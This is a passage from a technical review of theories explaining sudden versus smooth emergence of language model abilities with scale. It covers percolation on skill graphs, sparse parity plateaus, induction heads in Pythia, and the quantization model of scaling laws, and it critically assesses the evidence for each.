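If all of a test's questions come from a single level, accuracy rises steeply once as models grow. If the questions are spread over many neighbouring levels, the steep rises blend into a smooth one. If they come from separate groups of levels, accuracy rises, levels off and rises again. Nayak and Varshney call the flat stretches plateaus. In their example, two fifths of the questions centre on level 20 out of 100, two fifths on level 60 and one fifth on level 95, so accuracy should level off near 40 percent and again near 80 percent.

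The researchers conclude that a plateau may be a sign of further jumps, but benchmarks also level off for other reasons, such as wrong answer keys or questions that more scale won't help with. Whatever the cause, the plateau looks the same until the next rise. The curves in the paper come from parameters the researchers chose and don't fit any actual model. With a flexible enough mixture of levels, the theory can produce almost any rising curve, so the shape of a benchmark curve is weak evidence for it.

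Liao and colleagues use a giant component for a related purpose. After their learner has finished training, they draw a skill-association graph, in which two learned skills are linked if they appear in the same text. The graph shows whether the learner could get from one skill to another when predicting what comes next. Let k be the average number of skills per text, R the number of training texts per skill, and ζ the share of skills learned. A skill appears in kR texts on average, and each of these contains about kζ other learned skills. A giant component therefore exists if

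$$k^2 R\,\zeta > 1$$

Under this condition, a learner can know skills before it can connect them. With an average of one skill per text, the learner's error falls gradually as texts are added, but a giant component appears only at about 1.5 texts per skill. With five skills per text, the chain reaction through which the learner acquires most of the skills also connects them. A giant component requires at least 1.1 texts per skill, and this minimum occurs at an average of 1.29 skills per text. Simulations with 20,000 nodes departed from these formulas when texts had only one or two skills on average, because the formulas assume that the learner acquires each skill independently.

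These thresholds depend heavily on the learner. If it can handle texts with two unfamiliar skills instead of one, the threshold for texts with five skills falls from about 2.5 to 0.6 texts per skill. In a version of the theory with prerequisites, specialised texts teach almost nothing until the learner has seen enough basic ones. In one example, it needs about one basic text per basic skill, no matter how many specialised texts it gets.

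### Smooth loss from clusters of every size

Percolation can also produce a smooth curve. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) uses it to explain why the loss follows a power law. In Brill's theory, the graph describes the data themselves and doesn't change as the network learns. Two similar inputs are linked if the same function gives the right output for both. Writing a sonnet and writing Python code require different functions, so they belong to different clusters, and each cluster is a separate subtask. Brill treats the links as random because the format of the data has no particular relation to the structure of the world they describe.

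Far below the percolation threshold, all clusters are small, and above it one cluster dominates. At the threshold, there are clusters of every size. In data with many dimensions, the number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(−5/2). From this, Brill derives that the cluster with rank k, counting from the largest, has a size proportional to 1/k². If each cluster contributes to the loss in proportion to its size, and a network has learned the n largest, the remaining loss is

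$$\sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^2} \approx \frac{1}{n}$$

The excess loss is then inversely proportional to the network's capacity. With limited data, a network can learn a cluster only if at least one training example comes from it. A sample of D examples includes examples from about the √D largest clusters, so the remaining loss is proportional to 1/√D.

The predicted data exponent is 0.5, compared with 0.28 in the original Chinchilla fit and 0.37 in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. Brill takes the gap as a sign that language models could still use data somewhat more efficiently. The comparison for model size is not very informative, because the prediction depends on how parameters translate into capacity. The predicted exponent is 1 if capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, and 0.39 if it is proportional to the width of the network. The measured exponent is 0.34.

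The step from sizes to ranks looks doubtful. A cluster's rank k is the number of clusters at least as large, which falls as s^(−3/2) with cluster size s. Brill instead uses the share of inputs that lie in such clusters, which falls as s^(−1/2). Counting clusters makes size proportional to k^(−2/3). Most of the data would then lie in small clusters, and the loss would no longer fall as 1/n. His simulations match his formulas well over 50 random seeds, but they can't settle this point. He grew each cluster from a starting input, which produces large clusters as often as picking random inputs would, so the test builds in the same assumption. He also used a nearest-neighbour method that was given each input's cluster, rather than a neural network.

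Brill leaves open how clusters relate to abilities, and he calls the relation between scale and capabilities complex. To predict an ability, one would have to know which clusters it needs and how they rank, and he leaves the search for clusters in natural data to future work. Learning a cluster also does not have to be sudden. In his simulations, the error on a cluster stayed at the level of guessing until the learner had between 1 and about 20 examples from it, and then fell gradually along a power law. The density of links is also a free parameter. Brill expects real data to be near the threshold because data far below it look random and data far above it are very hard to learn, so people tend to collect something in between.

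### Do networks follow the paths?

Lubana and colleagues argue that their network must have inferred pairs it had never seen, because it scored 30–35 percent in the property phase, where memory alone could have given at most 20 percent. This argument is weak for sentences that the network generates itself, because a network that had only memorised could generate only pairs from its training data, all of which would be valid.

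Better evidence comes from the probabilities the network assigned to sentences with pairs from the training data, sentences with any valid pair, and sentences that broke the type constraints. The first two became more probable at the same moment and stayed close together, while the third became much less probable. Since 85 percent of valid pairs never occurred in training, this shows that the network had generalised to new ones.

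The model may not have followed paths, though. It could instead have sorted words into ten classes by which words they appear with, then accepted every pair within a class. The square-root law is consistent with both explanations because, as Lubana and colleagues point out, the number of links needed to detect groups in a random graph grows in the same way as the percolation threshold.

Limiting the number of steps in a path makes the transition later and more gradual. The threshold formula allows any number of steps, but most paths near the threshold are long, and a network with two layers may be able to follow only a few steps. If it can go through just one other entity, a typical pair needs about one path of three links. This happens when the number of links is around (|E||K|)^(2/3), which is about 3,000 for one class instead of 402. The predicted exponent also rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

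The evidence on transitive composition in large language models is mixed. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* found that even very large models often fail a combined task when they can do both parts separately. The models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned learned something general about combining skills, but a model can learn this without a path between the particular skills.

Following paths can also give wrong answers. A tower can be tall, a violinist can be tall, and a violinist can sneeze, so a path leads from "tower" to "sneeze". The artificial language avoids this problem because no property belongs to two classes. In English, many common adjectives apply to very different things, so a learner that accepted every connected pair would accept nonsense. To avoid this, the learner would have to weigh how densely two words are connected, which the simple threshold formula doesn't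 cover.

### Can anyone compute the threshold for real text?

Using the formula requires the number of points on each side, and the researchers chose both numbers for the artificial language. For a real ability, someone would have to decide whether the points are words, facts, concepts or skills. They would also need to know how many sightings a link requires and how many steps the model can take. In the experiment above, raising the number of sightings from one to four moved the predicted start from 126 to 7,300 iterations.

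Real text is also far from uniform, since a few words occur very often and most are rare. Lubana and colleagues derive a more general threshold for such graphs. Let k₁ be the number of properties an entity could be linked to, and k₂ the number of entities a property could be linked to. With angle brackets for averages,

$$p_c = \sqrt{\frac{\langle k_1\rangle\,\langle k_2\rangle}{\langle k_1(k_1-1)\rangle\,\langle k_2(k_2-1)\rangle}}$$

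Suppose every entity has 10 possible links. If only the distribution changes, so that 99 percent of entities have one possible link and 1 percent have 901, the average is still 10, but the threshold falls by a factor of about 9.5. A forecast for real text would therefore depend mostly on a small number of very common words, and it would be wrong if those words are poor indicators of what belongs together.

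There is some evidence that meanings form separate clusters. Brill cites a 2016 study by Youn and colleagues that compared many human languages and found groups of closely related concepts with few connections between them. But the study describes the structure of vocabulary and doesn't give the number of links a model needs for any particular ability. Lubana and colleagues suggest a more practical starting point. They propose looking for such structures in copies of open models, such as Pythia, saved during training, and checking whether those structures predict when abilities appear.

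## Why a single sparse pattern is learned suddenly

In the percolation account, a network's ability jumps once it has collected enough facts. A network can also improve suddenly on one small rule if the parts of that rule are useless on their own. It then makes almost no progress until it has learned the whole rule.

The standard example is sparse parity, the odd-or-even task that Nam and colleagues used, with k relevant bits hidden in a row of n random ones. If zeros count as +1 and ones as −1, the answer is a product over the hidden set S of relevant bits:

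$$y = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

Suppose four bits out of 51 matter. If a learner has found three of them and predicts their product, it is right only half the time, because the fourth bit reverses the answer in half of all cases. Every other wrong set does equally badly, whether it has too few bits or too many. The learner therefore can't find the set one bit at a time by checking whether its accuracy improves.

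There are 249,900 ways to choose four bits out of 51. In principle, 25 examples identify the right choice with over 99 percent probability, since each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. But finding the right choice can take a lot of computation. A method that learns only from noisy averages over examples, as neural network training usually does, needs on the order of n^k averages, where n is the length of the row and k is the number of relevant bits. With four relevant bits, doubling the length of the row means the search takes about 16 times as much computation. An algebraic shortcut exists if every answer in the data is correct, but it fails when even a small share of them is wrong.

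### Progress that the loss doesn't show

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of networks on rows of 10 to 30 bits, of which two to four determined the answer. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs in nearly every setting solved the task within 100,000 steps. In most networks, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose quickly to 100 percent. The exceptions were some wide networks with polynomial activation functions, which improved from the beginning.

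The training signal is present from the first step, but it is very faint. Training adjusts each weight, a parameter that multiplies one input, in the direction that reduces the loss. For a single neuron whose weights all start at 1, the average adjustment to weight i depends on how strongly y·xᵢ correlates with the majority vote of the bits, meaning whether most of them are +1. If bit i is relevant, it cancels out, so y·xᵢ is the product of the three other relevant bits. If bit i is irrelevant, y·xᵢ is a product of five bits. The majority vote correlates weakly with a product of three bits and even more weakly with a product of five.

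With 51 bits, the average signal is about 0.0011 for a relevant weight and 0.00007 for an irrelevant one. But each example contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the average, so it takes about 380,000 examples for the noise to shrink to the size of the larger signal. In general, the gap between the two signals shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), and the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1).

Barak and colleagues also worked out why accuracy rises so late, using an idealised network. It divides the input into k blocks with one relevant bit each, takes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums. The signal for each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights. If they all start at the same value v, they grow according to

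$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^{\,k-1}$$

For k = 4 and a starting value of 1, the solution is v = 1/√(1 − 2t). Accuracy depends on how v compares with the combined effect of the irrelevant bits. For blocks of 100 bits, and treating that combined effect as normally distributed, the equation gives:

| Share of training time | Relevant weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 50.0% |
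| 90% | 3.2 | 50.2% |
| 96% | 5.0 | 51.1% |
| 99% | 10.0 | 60.9% |
| 99.9% | 31.6 | 99.7% |

The relevant weights grow throughout, but accuracy hardly changes until the last few percent of the time. As the blocks get longer, the share of time the network spends near chance approaches 100 percent. The weights in this model grow without limit at the end, unlike real weights. But in ordinary networks, the researchers also saw the loss fall visibly only after the relevant weights had outgrown all the irrelevant ones.

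To make this progress measurable, they tracked the largest change in any single weight since the start of training:

$$\rho_t = \max_i \left| w_{t,i} - w_{0,i} \right|$$

A weight that receives only noise drifts in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, while a weight with a steady signal moves in proportion to the number of steps. The measure therefore grew faster when the network trained on parity than when it trained on noise, even while the loss was flat. It shows that the network is learning something, but the team didn't use it to predict when the loss would drop.

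The timing of the successes shows that the network isn't just trying random solutions until it hits the right one. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first attempt than on any later one, but in a million runs, none succeeded near the start. Runs with the same starting weights also finished at similar times, even when they saw different examples. And a random search would speed up in proportion to the number of neurons searching in parallel, but in tests with up to 3 million neurons, adding more eventually stopped making the network faster. Extra neurons mainly reduced the number of runs that took unusually long.

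Those networks saw new examples at every step. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) reports that width helps more when data are limited. A wide network is more likely to contain a few neurons whose lucky starting weights let them learn the pattern from fewer examples. A larger model can therefore learn a parity that a smaller one misses on the same data.

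### The information exponent

Similar plateaus occur in a much broader class of tasks, called single-index targets. Here the answer depends on N inputs only through one hidden direction θ:

$$y = f(\theta \cdot x)$$

The learner has to find θ. The overlap m is the cosine of the angle between θ and the learner's current guess, so m = 1 means the learner has found θ. A random guess in N = 3,000 dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√N, or 0.018.

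Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, showed that the length of the plateau depends on a number they call the information exponent. To find it, write the average loss as a sum of powers of m. The information exponent is the lowest power above zero that appears in the sum. If it is k, and m is small, each training step changes the overlap by roughly

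$$m_{t+1} - m_t \approx \frac{\delta}{N}\, c\, m_t^{\,k-1}$$

where δ is the step size and c a positive constant. With k = 1, the push towards θ is constant, so there is no plateau. With k = 3, it is proportional to m², which makes it 750 times weaker at a random start in 3,000 dimensions than at an overlap of 0.5. The equation has the same form as the one for parity, with the exponent in place of the number of relevant bits.

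For normally distributed inputs, apart from logarithmic factors in some cases, the number of examples required is:

| Information exponent | Example of f | Examples required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x³ | N |
| 2 | x² | N log N |
| 3 | x³ − 3x | N² |
| k, if at least 3 | Hermite polynomial of degree k | N^(k−1) |

The function x³ tends to rise with x, which gives the learner an early clue. Subtracting 3x removes that trend, so x³ − 3x doesn't provide this clue. Without noise, finding the direction would take only about N^(k/2) steps, but noise forces the learner to take smaller steps, so it needs more of them.

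In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, Ben Arous and colleagues used 90 million examples for x³ − 3x, and the learner needed nearly all of them to reach a noticeable overlap. When they started it at an overlap of 0.5, it converged rapidly in a run with only 1.5 million examples. So most of the examples are used before any visible improvement.

The starting weights also affect the timing. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for sums of many such targets, the network finds each direction in a short window around a time that depends on the initial overlap. With an exponent of 4, a neuron that starts with twice the overlap finishes in a quarter of the time. Adding neurons improves the best starting overlap slowly, so going from 10 to 1,000 neurons would shorten the plateau only about threefold.

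### Induction heads and syntax in language models

Language models have to find sparse patterns too. Their attention heads determine how much each token draws on each earlier token, and an ability may require a head to pick out one or two tokens from hundreds.

Induction heads are one example. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the previous token to each token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) found that induction heads form between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the extra benefit that models got from a long context rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. The change was large enough to leave a bump in the overall loss curve.

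One-layer models, which can't combine two heads in this way, showed neither change. When the team altered the architecture so that one layer was enough, these models improved too. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced their use of context. For large models, the team showed only that the two changes coincided, sometimes using as few as 15 saved copies of a model.

Later work on simplified tasks supports the connection. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that the loss falls suddenly as induction heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

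*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar event in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, the loss fell steeply as some heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Scores on a grammar test rose soon afterwards, and the jumps remained under continuous metrics. When the researchers penalised these attention patterns throughout training, the grammatical abilities didn't develop. This is stronger evidence that the abilities depend on the patterns than the timing alone, although the penalty may also disturb other things the model needs to learn.

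### Fifty Pythia models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such events in the saved copies of the open Pythia models. They used ten seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), and each model trained for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens.

The main test was a single prompt containing a string of numbers, followed by the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. The researchers counted the ability as present if the finished model gave the correct token the highest probability. They then searched the saved copies for the first one that passed.

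Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten models passed at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The researchers saw the same general pattern with three other prompts: completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people received something.

In one model with 410 million parameters, the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 between one saved copy and the next. Exact-match scoring can't have caused this jump, because the probability of a single token is a continuous metric. The two copies were 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so the rise took less than 1 percent of the training run, but it may have been gradual within that interval.

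To find out what had changed, the team compared the copies just before and just after the jump. They gave both the same prompt, then replaced one head's attention pattern in the earlier copy with the same head's pattern from the later copy. They repeated this for each head and selected the 16 whose replacement most raised the probability of the correct token. Replacing all 16 patterns together recovered most of the jump. One of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token, and another to the token to be copied.

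The earlier copy could therefore do most of the remaining computation and mainly lacked information about where to attend. This is direct evidence of a cause, but the size of the effect is hard to judge because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. They also excluded heads that had only shifted their attention towards the first token.

Using a single prompt makes the jump look sharper than it would on a benchmark. When the team tried several copying prompts, the same model learned them at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. This may partly explain why Xia and colleagues saw accuracy on whole tasks grow gradually in OPT. The different prompts did share some heads. In seven models with 410 million parameters, the overlap between the sets of 16 heads was on average almost five times what would be expected by chance, but in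 one model it was only 1.4 times.

The results also limit what we can infer about a model's abilities from its loss. A blog post on the research, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), notes that Pythia models of the same size reached similar training losses but had different abilities. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss get nearly equal scores on benchmarks, but this evidently doesn't hold for every individual ability. Baherwani and colleagues tested only simple abilities in models with under a billion parameters, and they leave open whether complex abilities in larger models develop the same way.

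### Longer contexts and harder patterns

Real text has no known correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. In the linear map task, the model receives a row of S random bits and must output a second row. Each bit of the second row is the parity of the bits at s positions in the first row, and those s positions stay fixed throughout training.

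With 16 bits, three of them relevant to each answer, the overall loss fell in steps. At each step, the model abruptly learned one position in the new row. In the step examined closely, two heads changed at the same moment from spreading their attention widely to concentrating it on the relevant bits.

The researchers then biased every head towards the correct bits. The plateaus disappeared, and the model learned almost immediately. With eight relevant bits out of 16, it made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bias but finished in under 1,000 with it. Finding the relevant bits was therefore the slow part, while computing their parity was easy.

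With 8 bits in the row, the models learned every pattern. With 16, patterns in which about half the bits mattered were the hardest. With 32, the models learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps except patterns in which one bit or all 32 mattered. The blog post attributes the peak in difficulty to the number of possible patterns. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. This can't be the whole explanation, because there are only 496 ways to choose two bits out of 32, yet the paper doesn't list that case among the exceptions.

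The other task used cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on three neighbouring cells. The model had to work out from the context which of 256 rules applied. Although the relevant cells were always close together in the previous row, longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every row length. Changing the number of rules generally didn't affect the plateau's length. But because the researchers kept the number of tokens per batch fixed, models with longer rows also saw fewer examples per step.

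More attention heads improved learning on both tasks. The researchers suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently, so larger models have more chances to find it. They didn't test this explanation directly, and Barak and colleagues found no such parallel speed-up from adding neurons. But on the linear map task, models with 8 or 12 layers failed where a one-layer model succeeded. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a fixed learned way of mixing positions, learned the same task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on cellular automata.

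### From a jump in time to a jump across sizes

A plateau during training can produce a jump across finished models if larger models get through it sooner. Suppose the plateau lasts τ steps and gets shorter as a power of the number of parameters N, and every model trains for T steps. A finished model has the ability only if τ is less than T:

$$\tau(N) = \tau_0\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{b} < T \quad\Rightarrow\quad N > N^{*} = N_0\left(\frac{\tau_0}{T}\right)^{1/b}$$

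As an invented example, suppose the plateau lasts 200,000 steps for a model with 50 million parameters, and its length halves each time the parameter count quadruples. If training lasts 143,000 steps, a model needs more than about 98 million parameters to get past the plateau before training ends. A model with 90 million parameters is still on the plateau when training ends, while one with 110 million has passed it. The finished models differ greatly in ability, although their plateaus differ in length by only about 10 percent.

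In practice, starting weights change the length of the plateau, so some models below the threshold succeed and some above it fail. This makes the jump less sharp and produces the mix of successful and failed runs that Baherwani and colleagues saw in the smaller Pythia models.

The threshold also depends on the training budget. In the example, training for twice as long lowers it from 98 million to about 24 million parameters. Larger models that are also given more data have both a shorter plateau and more time to get past it. Two families of models could therefore acquire the same ability at very different sizes, as happened with arithmetic in GPT-3 and LaMDA.

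Training data can also change the length of the plateau. Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on artificial sequences and then on ordinary text. These models tended to learn earlier how to complete a repeated word, but they showed no consistent gain on numbered lists, and the comparison covered only four seeds. If a small model fails a test after training, we therefore can't tell whether it is too small for the ability or would have acquired it with more training or different data.

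## How many separate jumps add up to a smooth loss curve

Text contains a huge number of patterns, and a network can learn each one suddenly without learning them all at the same time. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) use this to explain smooth scaling laws in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. In their model, the loss curve is a staircase with so many small steps that it looks smooth.

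### From use frequencies to a power law

The quantization model assumes that knowledge comes in discrete units, which Michaud and colleagues call quanta. A unit might be a single fact or a rule for continuing a numbered list, and a network either has it or doesn't. The model also assumes that networks learn the most useful units first, so the loss depends only on how many units a network has learned. Finally, it assumes that the share of tokens that need a unit falls as a power of the unit's rank k:

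$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

The most common unit has rank 1, α is a positive number, and the constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to one. Michaud and colleagues assume this power law, whereas Brill tries to derive it from percolation.

In the simplest version, each token needs exactly one unit. Its loss is b before the network learns that unit and a afterwards. A network with the n most common units then has an average loss of

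$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The second step replaces the sum with an integral. The constant a is the unavoidable loss, so the excess loss falls as n^(−α). The result changes little if b varies between units. If rarer units start with a higher loss, the formula gains a term with an extra factor of log n, but the curve is still close to a power law.

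With α = 0.34, the Chinchilla exponent for parameters, the sum gives:

| Units learned | Excess loss left | Share of it that the next unit removes | Excess loss on tokens that need unit 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 3% | All of it |
| 100 | 17% | 0.3% | All of it |
| 1,000 | 8% | 0.03% | None |
| 10,000 | 4% | 0.003% | None |

The total falls by slightly more than half with each tenfold increase. The loss on tokens that need unit 500 doesn't change until the network learns that unit, and then the whole excess disappears. The steps also become harder to see as the network grows, because the next unit removes only about α/n of what is left.

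Suppose, hypothetically, that each unit takes up a million parameters. A model with 100 million parameters would then lack unit 500 and a model with a billion would have it, although their excess losses would differ only by a factor of about two.

### Parameters, data and training steps

To turn this into a scaling law, one has to say how many units a given amount of each resource can buy. Michaud and colleagues make a separate assumption for each:

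| Limiting resource | Assumption | Units learned, in proportion to | Exponent of the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | Every unit takes up the same number of parameters | N | α |
| Training examples (D), with repeated passes | A unit needs a fixed number of examples that use it | D^(1/(α+1)) | α/(α+1) |
| Training steps (S), with new data at each step | Learning time is inversely proportional to use frequency | S^(1/(α+1)) | α/(α+1) |

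A network can learn only the units that appear often enough in its training data. If learning a unit takes τ examples, the rarest unit the network can learn has the rank n at which D·pₙ = τ, which gives the exponent 1/(α+1) in the table. Data has the smaller scaling exponent because learning more units also means learning rarer ones. With α = 0.34, learning ten times as many units takes ten times the parameters but about 22 times the data.

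The Chinchilla fits give mixed support for this relation. The original parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, close to the fitted 0.28. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues has a parameter exponent of 0.35, which implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and concluded that the results were too messy to support or contradict their model.

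The assumptions also leave out how the resources interact. Michaud and colleagues treat parameters and data as separate limits, but in practice larger networks learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) proposes a joint law in which parameters and unique data together determine the number of units. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the same framework to argue that a more expressive architecture can also learn more units on the same budget.

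### Five hundred parity tasks in one network

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset called multitask sparse parity. Each input has 500 control bits, only one of which is on, followed by 100 task bits. The control bit that is on selects one of 500 parity tasks, each of which depends on its own set of three task bits. The frequency of the k-th most common task is proportional to k^(−1.4), so α is 0.4.

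The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, on training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples or on new examples at every step. The average loss fell roughly as a power law in the number of parameters, training examples and training steps. But the loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, as it does when a network learns a single parity. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency.

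The exponents matched less well. For training steps, the model predicts 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45. Michaud and colleagues found that rare tasks took less time to learn than expected, with learning time proportional to frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, but this would raise the predicted exponent only to 0.35. The short list of tasks may explain some of the remaining gap. On an infinite list, going from 10 to 100 learned tasks would leave 41 percent of the excess loss, but on a list of 500 it leaves 24 percent, because there are no tasks after the 500th.

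The experiment shows that many sudden improvements can add up to a nearly smooth loss curve in a real network. It can't show that language works this way, because the researchers built the separate tasks and their frequencies into the data.

### Looking for units in Pythia

Michaud and colleagues then examined seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embedding layers, on about 10 million tokens of test text. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size. For most, it improved at several sizes. The researchers borrow terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one unit and polygenic if it depends on many. A polygenic token would have a smooth loss curve for the same reason the total loss does.

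This interpretation fits the curves, but the researchers inferred the number of units from the shape of each curve and had no independent way to count them. They also had only one training run per size, so a sharp drop might be an accident of that run. The losses also didn't fall into two groups, solved and unsolved, as they would if every token needed exactly one unit.

The researchers tried to identify the units directly by clustering tokens. They computed the gradient for each token, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss on it. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably uses some of the same components to predict them. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1, leaving out tokens it could have copied from earlier in the text, and grouped them by gradient. Many clusters made sense to people. One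 contained numbers that continued a sequence, and others contained the same word predicted for the same reason.

If the clusters correspond to units, their sizes should fall with rank in the same way as the frequencies with which the units are used. The average loss of the first six Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, which implies a slope of −1.08 on a logarithmic graph of cluster size against rank. The measured slope was −1.24, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

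This is weak support. The same method gave a slope of about −1.1 on multitask sparse parity, where the true slope is −1.4, an error larger than 0.2. The expected slope is also uncertain, because the formula describes excess loss, while the exponent of 0.083 describes average loss. The Chinchilla exponent does apply to excess loss, and it would imply a slope of −1.34, which fits the measurement equally well. The sample also contained only tokens that a very small model already predicted almost perfectly, so it can't show how common the harder units are.

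### Do models learn skills in the same order?

If models learn skills in order of how often they are used, models trained on similar text should learn them in a similar order. Liu and colleagues call their version of this idea the implicit curriculum hypothesis, and add that models should learn combined skills after the parts. They tested copies of ten models from four families, saved during training, on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations. For each model, they recorded when it first reached 80 percent accuracy on each task, then compared the order between every pair of models.

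The rank correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Copying came early, then changes of letter case, grammatical forms and translation, and harder reasoning and combined tasks came towards the end. The correlation between Amber and Crystal, two models with very different training data, was 0.87.

The agreement depends on how one defines learning. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded when a model first reached 80 percent of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and the lowest was 0.08. They suggest that a weak model can get close to its own low best score early without being able to do the task. Another possible reason is that they ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last. If several models fail the same hard tasks, these ties raise the correlation under a fixed threshold.

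The quantization model predicts a stable order, but one would also appear if some tasks were harder than others. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often each skill is useful in the training text, so their result doesn't show that frequency determines the order.

They also predicted learning curves from a model's internal activity. For each task, they averaged the activity at the point where the model starts its answer, then predicted the accuracy curve of a combined task from the curves of tasks with similar activity. Across 26 combined tasks, the average squared correlation between predicted and actual curves was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error in accuracy grew by 13.5 percentage points. However, they kept only activity from correct answers, so the method can reconstruct how an ability developed only after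 some model has acquired it.

### Jumps hidden in a flat loss curve

A single token can benefit from several skills, so even its own loss curve may hide jumps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to separate them. Training moves a network's parameters through a space with millions of dimensions. POLCA picks a small set of directions b in that space, chosen because the loss curves most sharply along them, and splits each change in a token's loss among them:

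$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

Here x is the token and θ the parameters. The first factor measures how steeply the token's loss changes along b, and the second measures how far training moved the parameters in that direction. The full method also corrects for curvature. The researchers then group tokens whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

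The first test used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping digits by their ordinary loss curves largely separated them by position in the answer, but not by whether they required carrying a one. In the group with the highest share of carries, 51 percent of the digits involved one, compared with 97 percent when the digits were grouped using POLCA.

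The researchers also counted hidden breakthroughs, meaning groups whose curves sped up most after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. These made up 35.5 percent of the POLCA groups and none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But every curve has a moment when it speeds up most, however gentle the change, so this count shows that learning continued after the loss levelled off but doesn't by itself show that the learning was sudden.

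In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups of tokens with a recognisable grammatical pattern, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some groups showed sharp changes along one direction while their ordinary loss stayed smooth. Movements in other directions can offset such a change or spread it out, so it doesn't mean that the model suddenly predicted those tokens better. Kangaslahti and colleagues also note that a single direction may mix several concepts, and that the method would need much more computation for larger models.

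### When the sum would not be smooth

A sum of jumps is smooth only if each jump is small compared with the total. With only a few units, each jump is large enough to see. A single unit can also visibly change the curve if it helps predict enough tokens, as induction heads did when they produced a bump in the overall loss.

Steps in the loss curve also stay visible if the frequencies fall too steeply, even when the list of units is infinite. If each unit were half as common as the one before, every new unit would remove half of the remaining excess loss, no matter how many the network had already learned.

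The jumps also have to be spread out in time. If a thousand units were equally common and equally hard, a network would learn them at about the same moment, and the total loss would drop once. Ren and colleagues make this point about their own sums of tasks, which produce a power law only when there are many tasks and their learning times differ widely.

Many jumps can happen together when units depend on one another. In the example with α = 0.34, suppose that units 101 to 1,000 all require one further skill that the network learns late. The excess loss would stall at about 17 percent of its starting value until the network learned that skill. It could then fall to about 8 percent almost at once if the training data already contained enough examples of all these units. Michaud and colleagues treat units as independent and acknowledge that a hierarchy might be more realistic. The smoothness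 of real loss curves suggests that no large share of the units depends on a single late skill, but it doesn't rule out such bottlenecks within a narrow subject.

### Are the units real?

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They concede that it may be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process than to assume that most tokens depend on many hidden units. A power law in the loss fits either view, since Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan had earlier derived one without any discrete units, from a network that approximates a continuous function more and more finely. Smooth curves for single tokens also fit either view, because enough small steps can closely match any smooth decline.

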